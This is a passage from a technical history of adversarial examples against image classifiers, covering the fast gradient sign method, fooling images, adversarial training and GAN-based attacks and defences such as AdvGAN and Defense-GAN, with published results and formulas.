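By December 2014 Goodfellow had joined Szegedy at Google. That month, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, they and their colleague Jonathon Shlens proposed a simple explanation for why small changes to an input fool neural networks, and used it to derive a much faster attack. Nguyen and colleagues published their fooling images the same month. Both findings matter for GANs because a GAN's generator also learns to produce inputs that a classifier will accept.

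### Many small changes

A digital image usually records each pixel at one of 256 levels and loses any finer detail. A classifier should therefore ignore a perturbation that changes every pixel by less than the gap between two levels. But a linear classifier adds up the effects of all the changes, so the perturbation may still affect its output.

Suppose the classifier has weights *w*, and the attacker may change each of *n* input values by at most *ε*. A perturbation *η* changes the score by *w*·*η*. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker moves every value by the full *ε* in the direction of its weight's sign, so *η* = *ε* sign(*w*). The score then rises by

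*w*·*η* = *ε* Σ |*wᵢ*| = *ε m n*,

where *m* is the average size of the weights. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If *m* is 0.1 and *ε* is 0.1, the score rises by 0.1 × 0.1 × 784 = 7.84. In a two-class classifier with a sigmoid output, that is enough to take the probability of the wrong class from 2% to 98%.

Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because the effects of the individual pixels mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.1 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the change in the score has a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.28. The attacker's change is 28 times as large, although no pixel moves any further. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that random noise was nearly harmless.

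Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy suggested that neural networks have the same weakness because they are too linear. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* notes that researchers commonly thought the opposite at the time. But many networks are built from rectified linear units, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is exactly linear within each of many regions of its input space. Engineers choose these units because they make networks easier to train, and tune sigmoid networks to stay on the nearly straight part of the curve for the same reason. If the explanation is right, this linearity also makes the networks easy to fool.

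### One step along the gradient

If the loss *J* is nearly linear close to an input *x*, a small perturbation changes it by about *η*·∇ₓ*J*, where ∇ₓ*J* is the input gradient. The gradient now plays the part of the weights in the linear case, so the most harmful perturbation is

*η* = *ε* sign(∇ₓ*J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*)).

Here *θ* are the network's weights and *y* is the correct class. This attack, the fast gradient sign method, needs one backward pass through the network, whereas the L-BFGS attack needed a long search for every image. The attack at the start of this history, on the classifier with weights (2, −1), was an example with *ε* = 0.15. The method is exact in that case because the classifier is linear.

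The best-known demonstration used GoogLeNet, Google's winning entry in the ImageNet competition. GoogLeNet classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a perturbation with *ε* = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The photograph looked the same, but GoogLeNet now classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. It classified the perturbation alone as a nematode, with only 8.2% confidence, so the attack evidently did not work by adding a faint picture of a gibbon.

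They measured the method's success on smaller images:

| Classifier | Images | *ε* | Error on altered images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (softmax regression) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

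A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the distance from black to white, and people can see it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels essentially record either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits easily. That is reasonable, but Szegedy and colleagues had fooled their small MNIST networks every time with an average distortion of about 0.06, using a method that took more computation.

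### Directions instead of pockets

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples lie in small, scattered pockets. To test this, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took an image of a 4 and moved it different distances along the direction given by the fast gradient sign method. The network's score for each digit was a nearly piecewise linear function of the distance, and its wrong answers stayed the same over wide ranges of distance. They concluded that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches.

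This also helps explain transfer. A perturbation can fool a second network if it is large enough and points even roughly along that network's gradient. Networks trained for the same task should have learned similar weights, so their gradients should be similar too.

Different networks also tend to give the same wrong answer to an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed this to the networks all resembling the same linear classifier. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave them to a linear classifier and an RBF network, which is far from linear because it responds only to inputs near a stored point. When the maxout network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks.

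The difference of 30 percentage points supports the linear explanation. However, even the RBF network agreed far more often than chance, since two classifiers choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would agree only 11% of the time. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took its similar rate of agreement with the linear classifier as a sign that it too is partly linear in its behavior, though they acknowledge that their hypothesis doesn't explain every shared mistake. A simpler possibility is that some digits look alike, so a damaged 4 is more likely to be mistaken for a 9 than for a 0.

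They also tested whether averaging several networks would remove adversarial examples, as it should if the examples came from the quirks of individual networks. An ensemble of twelve still misclassified 91.1% of the examples made to fool it. Another hypothesis was that a model trained to represent the data might learn to tell real inputs from fake ones and be confident only about the real ones. But a kind of deep Boltzmann machine that Goodfellow had helped develop in 2013 misclassified only 0.88% of ordinary digits and 97.5% of adversarial ones, so generative training alone is not enough to prevent the problem.

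### Evolving images that fool a network

Nguyen and colleagues, at Wyoming and Cornell, had hoped to produce recognisable pictures. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs a network's confidence in each class but not its gradient:

1. For each class, keep the image that has so far received the highest confidence.
2. Pick one of these images and change it at random.
3. Give the changed image to the network.
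4. If it receives a higher confidence for any class than that class's current image, replace the current image with it.

The algorithm represented images in two ways. With direct encoding, it changed pixel values, starting from random noise. With indirect encoding, it changed a small network that calculated each pixel's colour from its position. Indirect encoding tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns, and users of the website Picbreeder had already evolved recognisable pictures with it by picking the ones they liked.

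The classifiers were LeNet, a network trained on MNIST, and a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

| Training images | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST | Indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The static that Nguyen and colleagues evolved by direct encoding fooled the ImageNet network much less often than it fooled LeNet. The ImageNet network's confidence reached 99% or more for only 45 of the 1,000 classes. Indirect encoding produced images that fooled the network for most classes.

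Nguyen and colleagues also repeated the gradient search of Simonyan and colleagues, but aimed for high confidence rather than a recognisable picture. Starting from the average ImageNet picture with a little noise added, they followed the gradient until the network's confidence reached 99.99%. The results were mostly unrecognisable. A penalty on large pixel values made them easier to recognise but slightly lowered the confidence.

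The indirectly encoded images had some features of the classes the network assigned them. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many images repeated the same element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. This suggests that its classifications depended on the characteristic parts of an object and little on how they fit together. Some images resembled their class once a viewer knew what it was, and an art competition at the University of Wyoming accepted some of the images for display.

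The images also transferred, though less often between networks of different designs. A second copy of the ImageNet network, trained from different random weights, gave the same label to 64% of the images on average. AlexNet gave the same label to 21% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet did so for 17% of those evolved for AlexNet.

Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation was that a classifier divides up the whole input space, so the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part containing real examples. An image deep inside such a region can receive high confidence without resembling anything in the training data. Vasconcelos had given much the same explanation in 1995. Nguyen and colleagues expected a generative model might help, because it could also estimate how probable an image was and discount its answer if the image was improbable. The experiment with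 the Boltzmann machine does not rule this out, since Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested only which class the machine chose.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy thought that evolution was unnecessary for making fooling images. They gave 10,000 samples of random noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST, and it assigned 98% of them to some digit with a probability above one half. A linear classifier did this for 60%, and an RBF network for none. Linear scores grow with distance from the training data, so the linear explanation predicts confident mistakes of this kind. However, the noise had a standard deviation of 1, whereas MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1. About two-thirds of the noise values fell outside that range, so the samples were further from the data than any real image could be.

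### Retraining on fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to train networks to reject fooling images, much as Bromley and Denker had trained a digit recogniser on rubbish images. They added an eleventh class to MNIST and filled it with 6,000 evolved images. They trained a new network on the enlarged dataset, evolved images to fool that network, added 1,000 of them to the extra class, and repeated the process. After fifteen rounds the extra class held a quarter of the training images, but they could still evolve fooling images as easily as before.

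The same defence worked better on ImageNet. After Nguyen and colleagues retrained the network with 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, its median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Retraining with a smaller share of fooling images did not prevent fooling. The retrained network also labelled 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder as fooling images. It seems to have learned to detect the drawing method, which is less useful than detecting meaningless images in general.

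These rounds resemble GAN training because one process makes images and a classifier learns to separate them from real ones. On MNIST, the rounds did not produce realistic digits. However, Nguyen and colleagues retrained the classifier completely between searches, whereas a GAN adjusts both networks in small alternating steps. Their search also rewarded confidence in a particular digit, not general resemblance to the data. The result therefore shows that a classifier may accept unrealistic images, but it provides little evidence about whether GANs can work.

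### Training on the fast attack

The speed of the fast gradient sign method made adversarial training much cheaper. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained networks to minimise

*α J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) + (1 − *α*) *J*(*θ*, *x* + *ε* sign(∇ₓ*J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*)), *y*).

The first term is the loss on the original image, and the second is the loss on the altered image with the same label. They set *α* to 0.5, so both terms count equally. The attack uses the network's current weights, so the altered images change as the network learns.

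For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation has a simple formula. With classes *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, adversarial training minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(*ε* Σ |*wᵢ*| − *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*))).

The formula printed in the paper is correct only for *y* = +1. The attack subtracts *ε* Σ |*wᵢ*| from the margin by which the classifier is right, just as Globerson and Roweis in 2006 had subtracted the effect of the worst deletions. L1 weight decay instead adds a multiple of Σ |*wᵢ*| to the loss. With weights (2, −1) and *ε* = 0.15, the attack reduces the margin by 0.45. For a correct answer with a margin of 0.3, this raises the loss from 0.55 to 0.77. With a margin of 5, the loss rises only from 0.007 to 0.011. Adversarial training therefore stops penalising the weights once the classifier is right by a wide enough margin, while weight decay continues to penalise them.

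On MNIST, adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. With a larger network and a different rule for when to stop training, the error averaged 0.782% over five runs. This was about as good as the best earlier result, 0.79%, for methods that ignore the arrangement of the pixels.

Szegedy and colleagues had not reported whether their retrained network was harder to fool. This time the researchers did, again with *ε* = 0.25:

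| Network attacked | Source of the examples | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Itself | 89.4% |
| Adversarially trained | Itself | 17.9% |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary network | 19.6% |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained network | 40.9% |
| Trained on random noise of ±0.25 per pixel | Fast gradient sign method | 86.2% |

The noise experiment shows that the direction of the training perturbations matters, not just their size. But the adversarially trained network remained overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% in its wrong answers. It was also slightly easier to fool with examples made for the ordinary network than with examples made for itself. This is odd, because knowing a network's gradient should make it easier to fool.

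Later researchers found a possible reason, called gradient masking. Training can make the gradient near an image misleading without removing the mistakes nearby, and an attacker who uses another network's gradient can still find them. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), this is why networks trained on this attack are harder to fool for attackers who know their weights than for attackers who don't. The difference in 2014 was less than two percentage points, so it is at most weak evidence of gradient masking.

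Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested the defence against a stronger attack called projected gradient descent. It takes many small steps:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*xₜ* + *a* sign(∇ₓ*L*(*θ*, *xₜ*, *y*)))

*L* is the loss, *a* is the step size, and Π moves the image back into the permitted range around the original if a step leaves it. The fast gradient sign method is this procedure with a single step. Mądry and colleagues found that, for large *ε*, networks trained on the one-step attack overfitted to its narrow set of examples and had no resistance to the many-step attack. Those networks were also poor at recognising ordinary images.

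Training on the many-step attack worked much better. With *ε* = 0.3, a network trained on MNIST classified 98.8% of ordinary digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. A network of the same design with normal training had scored 95.2% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so training for resistance lowered accuracy on those images.

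These figures are upper limits on how well the networks withstand attack, because a stronger attack might succeed more often. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 89.3% as the researchers increased the number of steps and restarts in the attack. They also restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images and found that it nearly always reached a similar loss, which supports the figures.

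### How far linearity explains the problem

A change of 7.84 may not alter the classifier's answer, because the original score is also a sum over 784 pixels. If many pixels support the right answer, the score may be 20 or more, which is too large for the change to reverse. Adding more pixels increases both numbers. High dimension therefore explains why a planned perturbation does more damage than random noise, but not why ordinary images are so close to being misclassified.

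The evidence from RBF networks is also weaker than it first appears. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy called these networks resistant, but the one they tested misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial examples. Its confidence did fall on the examples it got wrong, which is useful. A successful gradient attack does not prove that a classifier is nearly linear either, because Biggio and colleagues had already used gradients to fool support vector machines with RBF kernels.

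The 2014 explanation, in which a perturbation has to point along the gradient, also has limits when perturbations are larger. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the original gradient, and the match with the gradient weakened as the permitted change grew. They offered this as evidence against a 2017 theory about the directions in which adversarial examples lie. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, the fast gradient sign method produced an error rate of around 63–69% on ImageNet for values of *ε* from 2 to 32. If the response were linear, one would expect a sixteenfold increase in *ε* to make a much bigger difference.

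Mądry and colleagues also built their resistant networks from rectified linear units, so the units alone do not make a network easy to fool, and training must matter too. This agrees with a point Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made in the 2014 paper, that a deep network, unlike a linear classifier, can represent a function that resists perturbations. Mądry and colleagues found that this takes a larger network, because the boundaries between classes must be more complicated.

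The linear explanation works best for small changes to the input. Mądry and colleagues report that for such changes the loss is often close enough to linear for the one-step attack to find examples similar to those of the many-step attack. The linear explanation accounts for why an attack that takes so little computation works at all, and it explains transfer between models better than the earlier idea that adversarial examples lie in low-probability pockets of the input space.

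### Two minimax games

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described adversarial training as minimising the worst-case error on data that an adversary perturbs, and wrote that it could be "interpreted as learning to play an adversarial game". Mądry and colleagues stated the game as a general problem:

min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

The set *S* contains the permitted perturbations, such as those that change no pixel by more than *ε*. For each training example, the attacker looks for the perturbation *δ* that raises the loss most. Training then adjusts the classifier's weights *θ* to reduce the loss on the altered examples. Mądry and colleagues note that problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, long before adversarial examples or GANs.

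The GAN objective looks similar:

min over *G* of max over *D* of [ average of log *D*(*x*) + average of log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))) ]

But the classifier is on the opposite side. In adversarial training it minimises, and in a GAN the discriminator maximises.

| | Adversarial training of a classifier | GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Player that minimises | The classifier | The generator |
| Player that maximises | The attacker | The discriminator |
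| What the players vary | The classifier's weights, and a separate perturbation for each example | The weights of two networks |
| Limit on the inputs made to fool the classifier | Each stays close to a real example | None, except what the generator is able to produce |
| Correct answer for those inputs | The label of the original example | "Generated" |
| Ideal result | The classifier withstands every permitted change | The discriminator can only guess |
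| What engineers keep | The classifier | Usually the generator |

The limit on the inputs explains much of the difference in purpose between an attacker and a generator. An attacker who must stay close to a photograph already has a realistic image, whereas a generator has to make one from noise.

Unlike a generator, the attacker in adversarial training learns nothing from one example to the next. Mądry and colleagues' attack starts from a new random point each time training returns to an image.

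Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy noticed a related limitation of their method. The sign function is flat except where it jumps, so the training gradient adjusts the classifier to the current attack without accounting for how changing the weights would change the attack. They tried smoother attacks that avoided this problem, but training on them improved accuracy on ordinary images much less.

### One name for two procedures

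The published version of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, from March 2015, uses "adversarial training" to mean training a classifier on adversarial examples. In it, Goodfellow wrote about an adversarial game and about models that might distinguish real inputs from fake ones, but he did not cite his own GAN paper. The reference list does include three papers from 2013 with him as first author.

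Other researchers soon adopted the phrase in this sense. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, compared their method with adversarial training and named it accordingly. Virtual adversarial training looks for the small perturbation *r* that most changes the classifier's own probabilities, as measured by

KL(*p*(*y* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*y* | *x* + *r*)),

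and then trains the classifier to reduce that change. An ordinary adversarial perturbation makes the correct label less likely, so somebody has to supply the label. The virtual kind doesn't need one, so engineers can also train on unlabelled images. The plain input gradient is no help in finding *r*, because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when *r* is zero, and its slope there is zero too. The search has to use the curvature instead. According to Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, at most two pairs of forward and backward passes are enough to approximate the gradient that training needs. They called the directions "virtually" adversarial because no true label defines them. There is no generator or discriminator in this method, despite the name.

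A series of NIPS workshops called *Perturbations, Optimization, and Statistics* had brought the two subjects together. In 2012, a year before Szegedy and colleagues' paper and two years before GANs, its organisers were already asking how adversarial perturbations relate to regularisation (methods that keep a model from overfitting) and how to make structured predictions in zero-sum games. The programme for the 2014 workshop, held on 12 December, lists an invited talk by Goodfellow on GANs.

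His slides, titled *Generative adversarial networks* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), introduce GANs through generative models, as his other accounts do, even though this audience was interested in perturbations. They open with the success of deep networks at classification, then cover the uses of generative models and the drawbacks of Boltzmann machines and other existing methods. After explaining zero-sum games with the example of rock-paper-scissors, he asks whether one can design a game that "forces one player to learn to generate from the data distribution".

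In 2016 Goodfellow treated the subjects together in a chapter called "Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks", written with David Warde-Farley, his co-author on the GAN paper. It appeared in *Perturbations, optimization, and statistics*, an MIT Press book edited by Hazan, Papandreou and Tarlow that has the same title as the workshops. The book's table of contents lists about 17 pages on adversarial examples, one on adversarial training and eight on GANs. The section headings keep "adversarial training" separate from GANs, but the chapter's title covers both.

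By December 2016, "adversarial training" had acquired a second meaning. *Adversarial Training*, Lopez-Paz, Bottou and Radford's description of their NIPS workshop that month, applied the phrase to any set of machines that "learn together by pursuing competing goals", and gave GANs as the example. The workshop's list of topics also included attacks and regularisation based on adversarial perturbations. A paper from this period with "adversarial training" in its title may therefore use the phrase in either sense.

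## Generative networks as attackers and as defences, from 2017

By the end of 2016, researchers were discussing GANs and adversarial examples at the same workshops. Attackers still had to compute a new perturbation for each image. In March 2017, two researchers at Google trained a network to produce the perturbations instead.

### Training a network to attack

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network *g* that takes an image and returns an altered copy. A fixed classifier *f* should then assign the copy to a target class that the attacker has chosen. Training adjusts the weights of *g* to minimise, over many images *x*,

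*β*‖*g*(*x*) − *x*‖ + ‖*f*(*g*(*x*)) − *r*‖.

The first term keeps the copy close to the original, and *β* sets the weight of this term. The second compares the classifier's probabilities for the copy with a list of desired probabilities, *r*. To make *r*, Baluja and Fischer take the probabilities for the original image, set the target class to 1.5 times the highest of them, and rescale the list to add up to 1. If the classifier gives 0.7 to "3", 0.2 to "8" and 0.1 to "7", and the target is "7", the desired values are about 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54. The other classes keep their order, so the image shouldn't have to change much.

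The gradient passes back through the fixed classifier into the weights of *g*, much as it passes through a discriminator into a generator. Baluja and Fischer noticed the resemblance to GAN training, but they modelled their method on artistic style transfer. In 2015 Leon Gatys and colleagues restyled photographs by gradient search, a method that Baluja and Fischer trace to Linden and Kindermann's 1989 work on network inversion. A year later Dmitry Ulyanov and colleagues trained a network to get similar results in a single pass. Baluja and Fischer likewise replaced gradient search with a trained network, but for attacks. Trained attackers therefore have a documented link to network inversion that doesn't involve GANs.

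On MNIST they trained one attacking network per target digit. With the strictest setting of *β*, the attacks succeeded 62–69% of the time, depending on the network's design. With the loosest setting, they succeeded 89–96% of the time, but the digits were less faithful to the originals. The attacks transferred poorly to other classifiers. One set of attacking networks fooled the classifier it was trained against 82.5% of the time, but fooled four others only 8–29% of the time. Training against three classifiers at once raised the success rate on two classifiers not used in training to 35–70%.

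On ImageNet, the best attacking network made a strong classifier label 92.1% of photographs as soccer balls, while two others, trained to produce the label "volcano", almost never succeeded. Some attacking networks had learned to add nearly the same pattern to every photograph, in one case a faint piece of a soccer ball.

### Adding a discriminator

Baluja and Fischer measured closeness by distance between pixels, which is only a rough guide to what people notice, and suggested that a GAN's discriminator might make the images more realistic. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, working independently, built an attack of this kind and called it AdvGAN. Its generator *G* receives an image instead of noise and outputs a perturbation *G*(*x*). Training minimises a sum of three terms,

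*L*_adv + *α* *L*_GAN + *β* *L*_hinge,

where *α* and *β* set the relative importance of the second and third:

- *L*_adv is the target classifier's loss on *x* + *G*(*x*) for the wrong class the attacker wants. It is small when the attack works.
- *L*_GAN is the GAN value function from 2014, with altered images in place of generated ones.
- *L*_hinge is the average of max(0, ‖*G*(*x*)‖ − *c*). It penalises a perturbation only for the part of its length above a chosen limit *c*.

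The generator therefore has two classifiers to fool: the fixed target and a discriminator that keeps learning.

AdvGAN fooled an MNIST classifier 98.3% of the time with changes of at most 0.3 per pixel. The rate was 91.1% without the discriminator and 86.2% with an objective similar to Baluja and Fischer's. The discriminator's benefit is surprising, because it adds a requirement, which would normally make an attack harder. Once trained, the generator produced 1,000 adversarial examples in under a hundredth of a second. The fast gradient sign method took 0.06 seconds to produce as many, and searching separately for each one took more than three hours in total.

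Xiao and colleagues also attacked classifiers whose weights they did not use, by training a substitute on the target's outputs. When they trained the substitute only once, on ordinary images, the attack succeeded 10–13% of the time on CIFAR-10. The rate rose to 79–82% when they alternated between updating the generator and updating the substitute with the target's outputs on the generator's latest images.

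They claimed that the altered images were realistic, and tested this on 100 photographs similar to those in ImageNet. The attack succeeded on all of them, and people who saw each altered photograph beside its original chose the altered one as more realistic 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. But no pixel had changed by more than 1% of its range, which would be hard to see whatever method produced the change, so the test provides little evidence that the discriminator helped.

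AdvGAN was much less successful against classifiers that had undergone adversarial training. It fooled them 6–19% of the time on MNIST and 14–29% on CIFAR-10, usually more often than rival attacks did. Xiao and colleagues made these examples without taking the defence into account. When they attacked Mądry and colleagues' public MNIST network directly, the network still classified 88.9% of the images correctly.

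Baluja and Fischer also proposed using attacking networks for defence, by training a classifier against a changing set of them. They noted that a GAN uses an easily trained discriminator to teach a generator that is hard to train, whereas their scheme would use easily trained generators to teach a classifier. The survey *Generative Models for Security* (2021) describes a defence closer to a GAN, in which the classifier takes the place of the discriminator and a network that makes adversarial examples takes the place of the generator.

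### Searching a generator's noise

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, objected that perturbed images are unnatural and so unlikely to appear in ordinary use. They cited Dalvi and colleagues' work on spam filters and Szegedy and colleagues' work on neural networks, but wanted to find mistakes that classifiers might make without an attacker.

They trained a GAN on ordinary images, and then an inverter *I*, a network that estimates which noise would make the generator produce a given image. For an image *x*, the adversarial example is

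*x*\* = *G*(*z*\*), where *z*\* is the *z* closest to *I*(*x*) for which *f*(*G*(*z*)) ≠ *f*(*x*).

The search draws thousands of random points close to *I*(*x*), turns each into an image, and runs the classifier on it. If the predicted label never changes, the search tries points further away. Every candidate is an image the generator can produce, so the changes affect strokes and shapes instead of adding noise across the image. Dimming the vertical stroke of a 5, for instance, caused one network to classify it as a 3.

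The search needs only the classifier's outputs, so Zhao and colleagues could also apply it to random forests, which have no useful gradient, and to text. They searched for English sentences that Google Translate handled badly and found that its German translations sometimes left out a verb.

In a small study of 20 digits, people judged that 88% of the examples made for a random forest looked handwritten, and 71% of those made for a more accurate neural network. The average distance from the originals in the noise space was 1.61 for the neural network's examples and 1.24 for the random forest's. Across 80 MNIST classifiers, the more accurate ones generally needed larger changes, so Zhao and colleagues suggested using this distance to compare classifiers when no labelled data are available.

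The definition is flawed because it requires the classifier's answer to change but not to be wrong. To change the answer from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and changed a tree into a tower. If the new picture shows a tower, the classifier has made no mistake. Biggio and colleagues' density term caused the same problem in 2013, when it made a 3 look like a 7. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a small move in the noise space preserves the class.

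### Adversarial examples without an original

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, did away with the original image. They wrote *o*(*x*) for the class a person would give an image, and compared two definitions:

- A perturbation-based adversarial example is an image *x* within a distance *ε* of some test image *x′*, where *f*(*x′*) = *o*(*x′*) = *o*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*).
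- An unrestricted adversarial example is any realistic image *x* for which *o*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*).

The second definition excludes fooling images, because static has no correct class. Taken literally, though, it includes every ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong, even if nobody meant to cause the mistake. Goodfellow's broad definition requires an attacker who intends to cause a mistake, but the classifier doesn't have to make one.

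To find such images, Song and colleagues used a GAN whose generator takes a class label as well as noise. An auxiliary classifier *c*, trained with the GAN, checks that the image belongs to the requested class. The attack searches for noise *z* that minimises

−log *f*(*target* | *G*(*z*)) − *λ*₂ log *c*(*source* | *G*(*z*)) + (*λ*₁/*m*) Σ max(|*zᵢ* − *zᵢ*⁰| − *ε*, 0).

The first term rewards images that the target classifier misclassifies, and the second rewards images that the auxiliary classifier classifies correctly. The third keeps the *m* values of *z* close to a random starting point *z*⁰, because otherwise the search might keep finding the same image.

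The auxiliary classifier can be fooled too. *AT-GAN* (2019) objects that an image the classifier accepts may not look realistic to a person, so the method needs human judges. Song and colleagues did use human judges, having five paid workers label each image and taking the majority decision. The workers could also reject an image as not belonging to any class.

Song and colleagues tested adversarially trained classifiers and two "certified" ones. A certified classifier comes with a proof that perturbations below a stated size can change at most a certain share of its answers.

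| Classifier | Images | Success of small perturbations | Success of unrestricted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' network | MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| Adversarially trained | House numbers | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Adversarially trained | Faces, labelled male or female | 20.5% | 91.1% |
| First certified defence | MNIST | At most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| Second certified defence | MNIST | At most 5.8% | 88.8% |

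The last two columns measure different things. For the certified defences, every generated image fooled the classifier, and the success rate is the share that people assigned to the intended class. This rate depends on the quality of the generator as well as the weakness of the classifier. For the digit 1, it was only 48% and 57%. Song and colleagues point out that the results do not disprove the certificates, which cover only small changes to existing images.

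When people saw a generated image next to a real digit, they picked out the generated one 77–78% of the time. Perturbed images were easier to spot, at 88–93%, when the perturbations were large enough to defeat the certified defences about as often as the generated images did. Digits made to fool Mądry and colleagues' network transferred moderately to five other classifiers, which still classified 77–95% of them correctly.

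Song and colleagues considered AdvGAN and DeepDGA the closest earlier methods to theirs. In 2016, DeepDGA used a GAN to generate adversarial domain names, so security researchers had combined GANs with adversarial examples before the image attacks of 2017 and 2018.

### Replacing the input with a generated image

If a generator has learned what real images look like, it might also help a classifier ignore perturbations. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a GAN on unaltered images and placed its generator in front of the classifier. For each incoming image *x*, the defence looks for the noise whose output is nearest,

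*z*\* = the *z* that minimises ‖*G*(*z*) − *x*‖²,

and gives the classifier *G*(*z*\*) instead of *x*. This is network inversion applied to a generator. The search may get stuck, so the defence usually tried ten random starting points, with 200 gradient steps from each.

The linear classifier with weights (2, −1) shows why this might work. Suppose the generator can produce only points of the form (*z*, *z* + 0.1), which include the original input (0.4, 0.5). The attack at the start of this history moved that input to (0.25, 0.65), which the classifier labelled B. The nearest point the generator can produce is the original input, so the defence removes the perturbation and the classifier labels the result A again.

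The table gives the accuracy of four MNIST classifiers under the fast gradient sign method with *ε* = 0.3. In the last column, the attacker did not know the classifier or the defence and used a substitute classifier.

| Classifier | No attack | Attack, no defence | Defense-GAN, attacker knows everything | Defense-GAN, attacker uses a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.7% | 21.7% | 98.8% | 91–93% |
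| B | 96.2% | 2.2% | 95.6% | 88–91% |
| C | 99.6% | 33.1% | 98.9% | 92–94% |
| D | 99.2% | 3.8% | 98.0% | 92–93% |

Samangouei and colleagues reported accuracy between 91.6% and 98.9% against a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for a perturbation over many steps. They argued that gradient attacks would have difficulty because the attacker must follow the gradient back through all 200 steps of the defence's own search. They also warned that the defence depended on a well-trained GAN.

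### Why Defense-GAN fell short

In the table, the attacker with full knowledge did worse against all four classifiers than the attacker who used a substitute. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists this pattern among the signs of gradient masking. The adversarially trained network of 2014 had shown the same pattern, but with a much smaller gap.

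"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR conference and found that seven, including Defense-GAN, relied on obstructing the gradients that attackers use. Defense-GAN's long search for a generated image close to the input acts like an extremely deep network, through which gradients can become vanishingly small or extremely large.

Athalye and colleagues first looked for adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, and found images that looked like the originals but that the classifier got wrong. A perfect version of the defence would return such an image unchanged, so its accuracy against this attack would be zero. In the two-value example, the attacker would lower *z* from 0.4 to below 0.1, which moves each value by more than 0.3. Without the defence, a move of 0.1 was enough. The attack therefore requires larger changes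 but is still possible, and with real digits the necessary changes were still small.

In practice, Defense-GAN was imperfect because its search often failed to return the generator's own images unchanged. Athalye and colleagues therefore used a second attack that approximated the gradient instead of following it through the search. It succeeded 45% of the time, reducing the defence's accuracy to 55%. By their account, the theoretically optimal attack failed only because of imperfections in the defence, so a better search might have made Defense-GAN easier to defeat.

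PixelDefend, which used a different generative model for the same purpose, did worse. Its designers had claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9%. They could not refute the claims made for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on the same images.

*Generative Models for Security* points out that unrestricted examples may also get past such defences, because an image made by a generator contains no separate perturbation to remove.

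### Diffusion models take over

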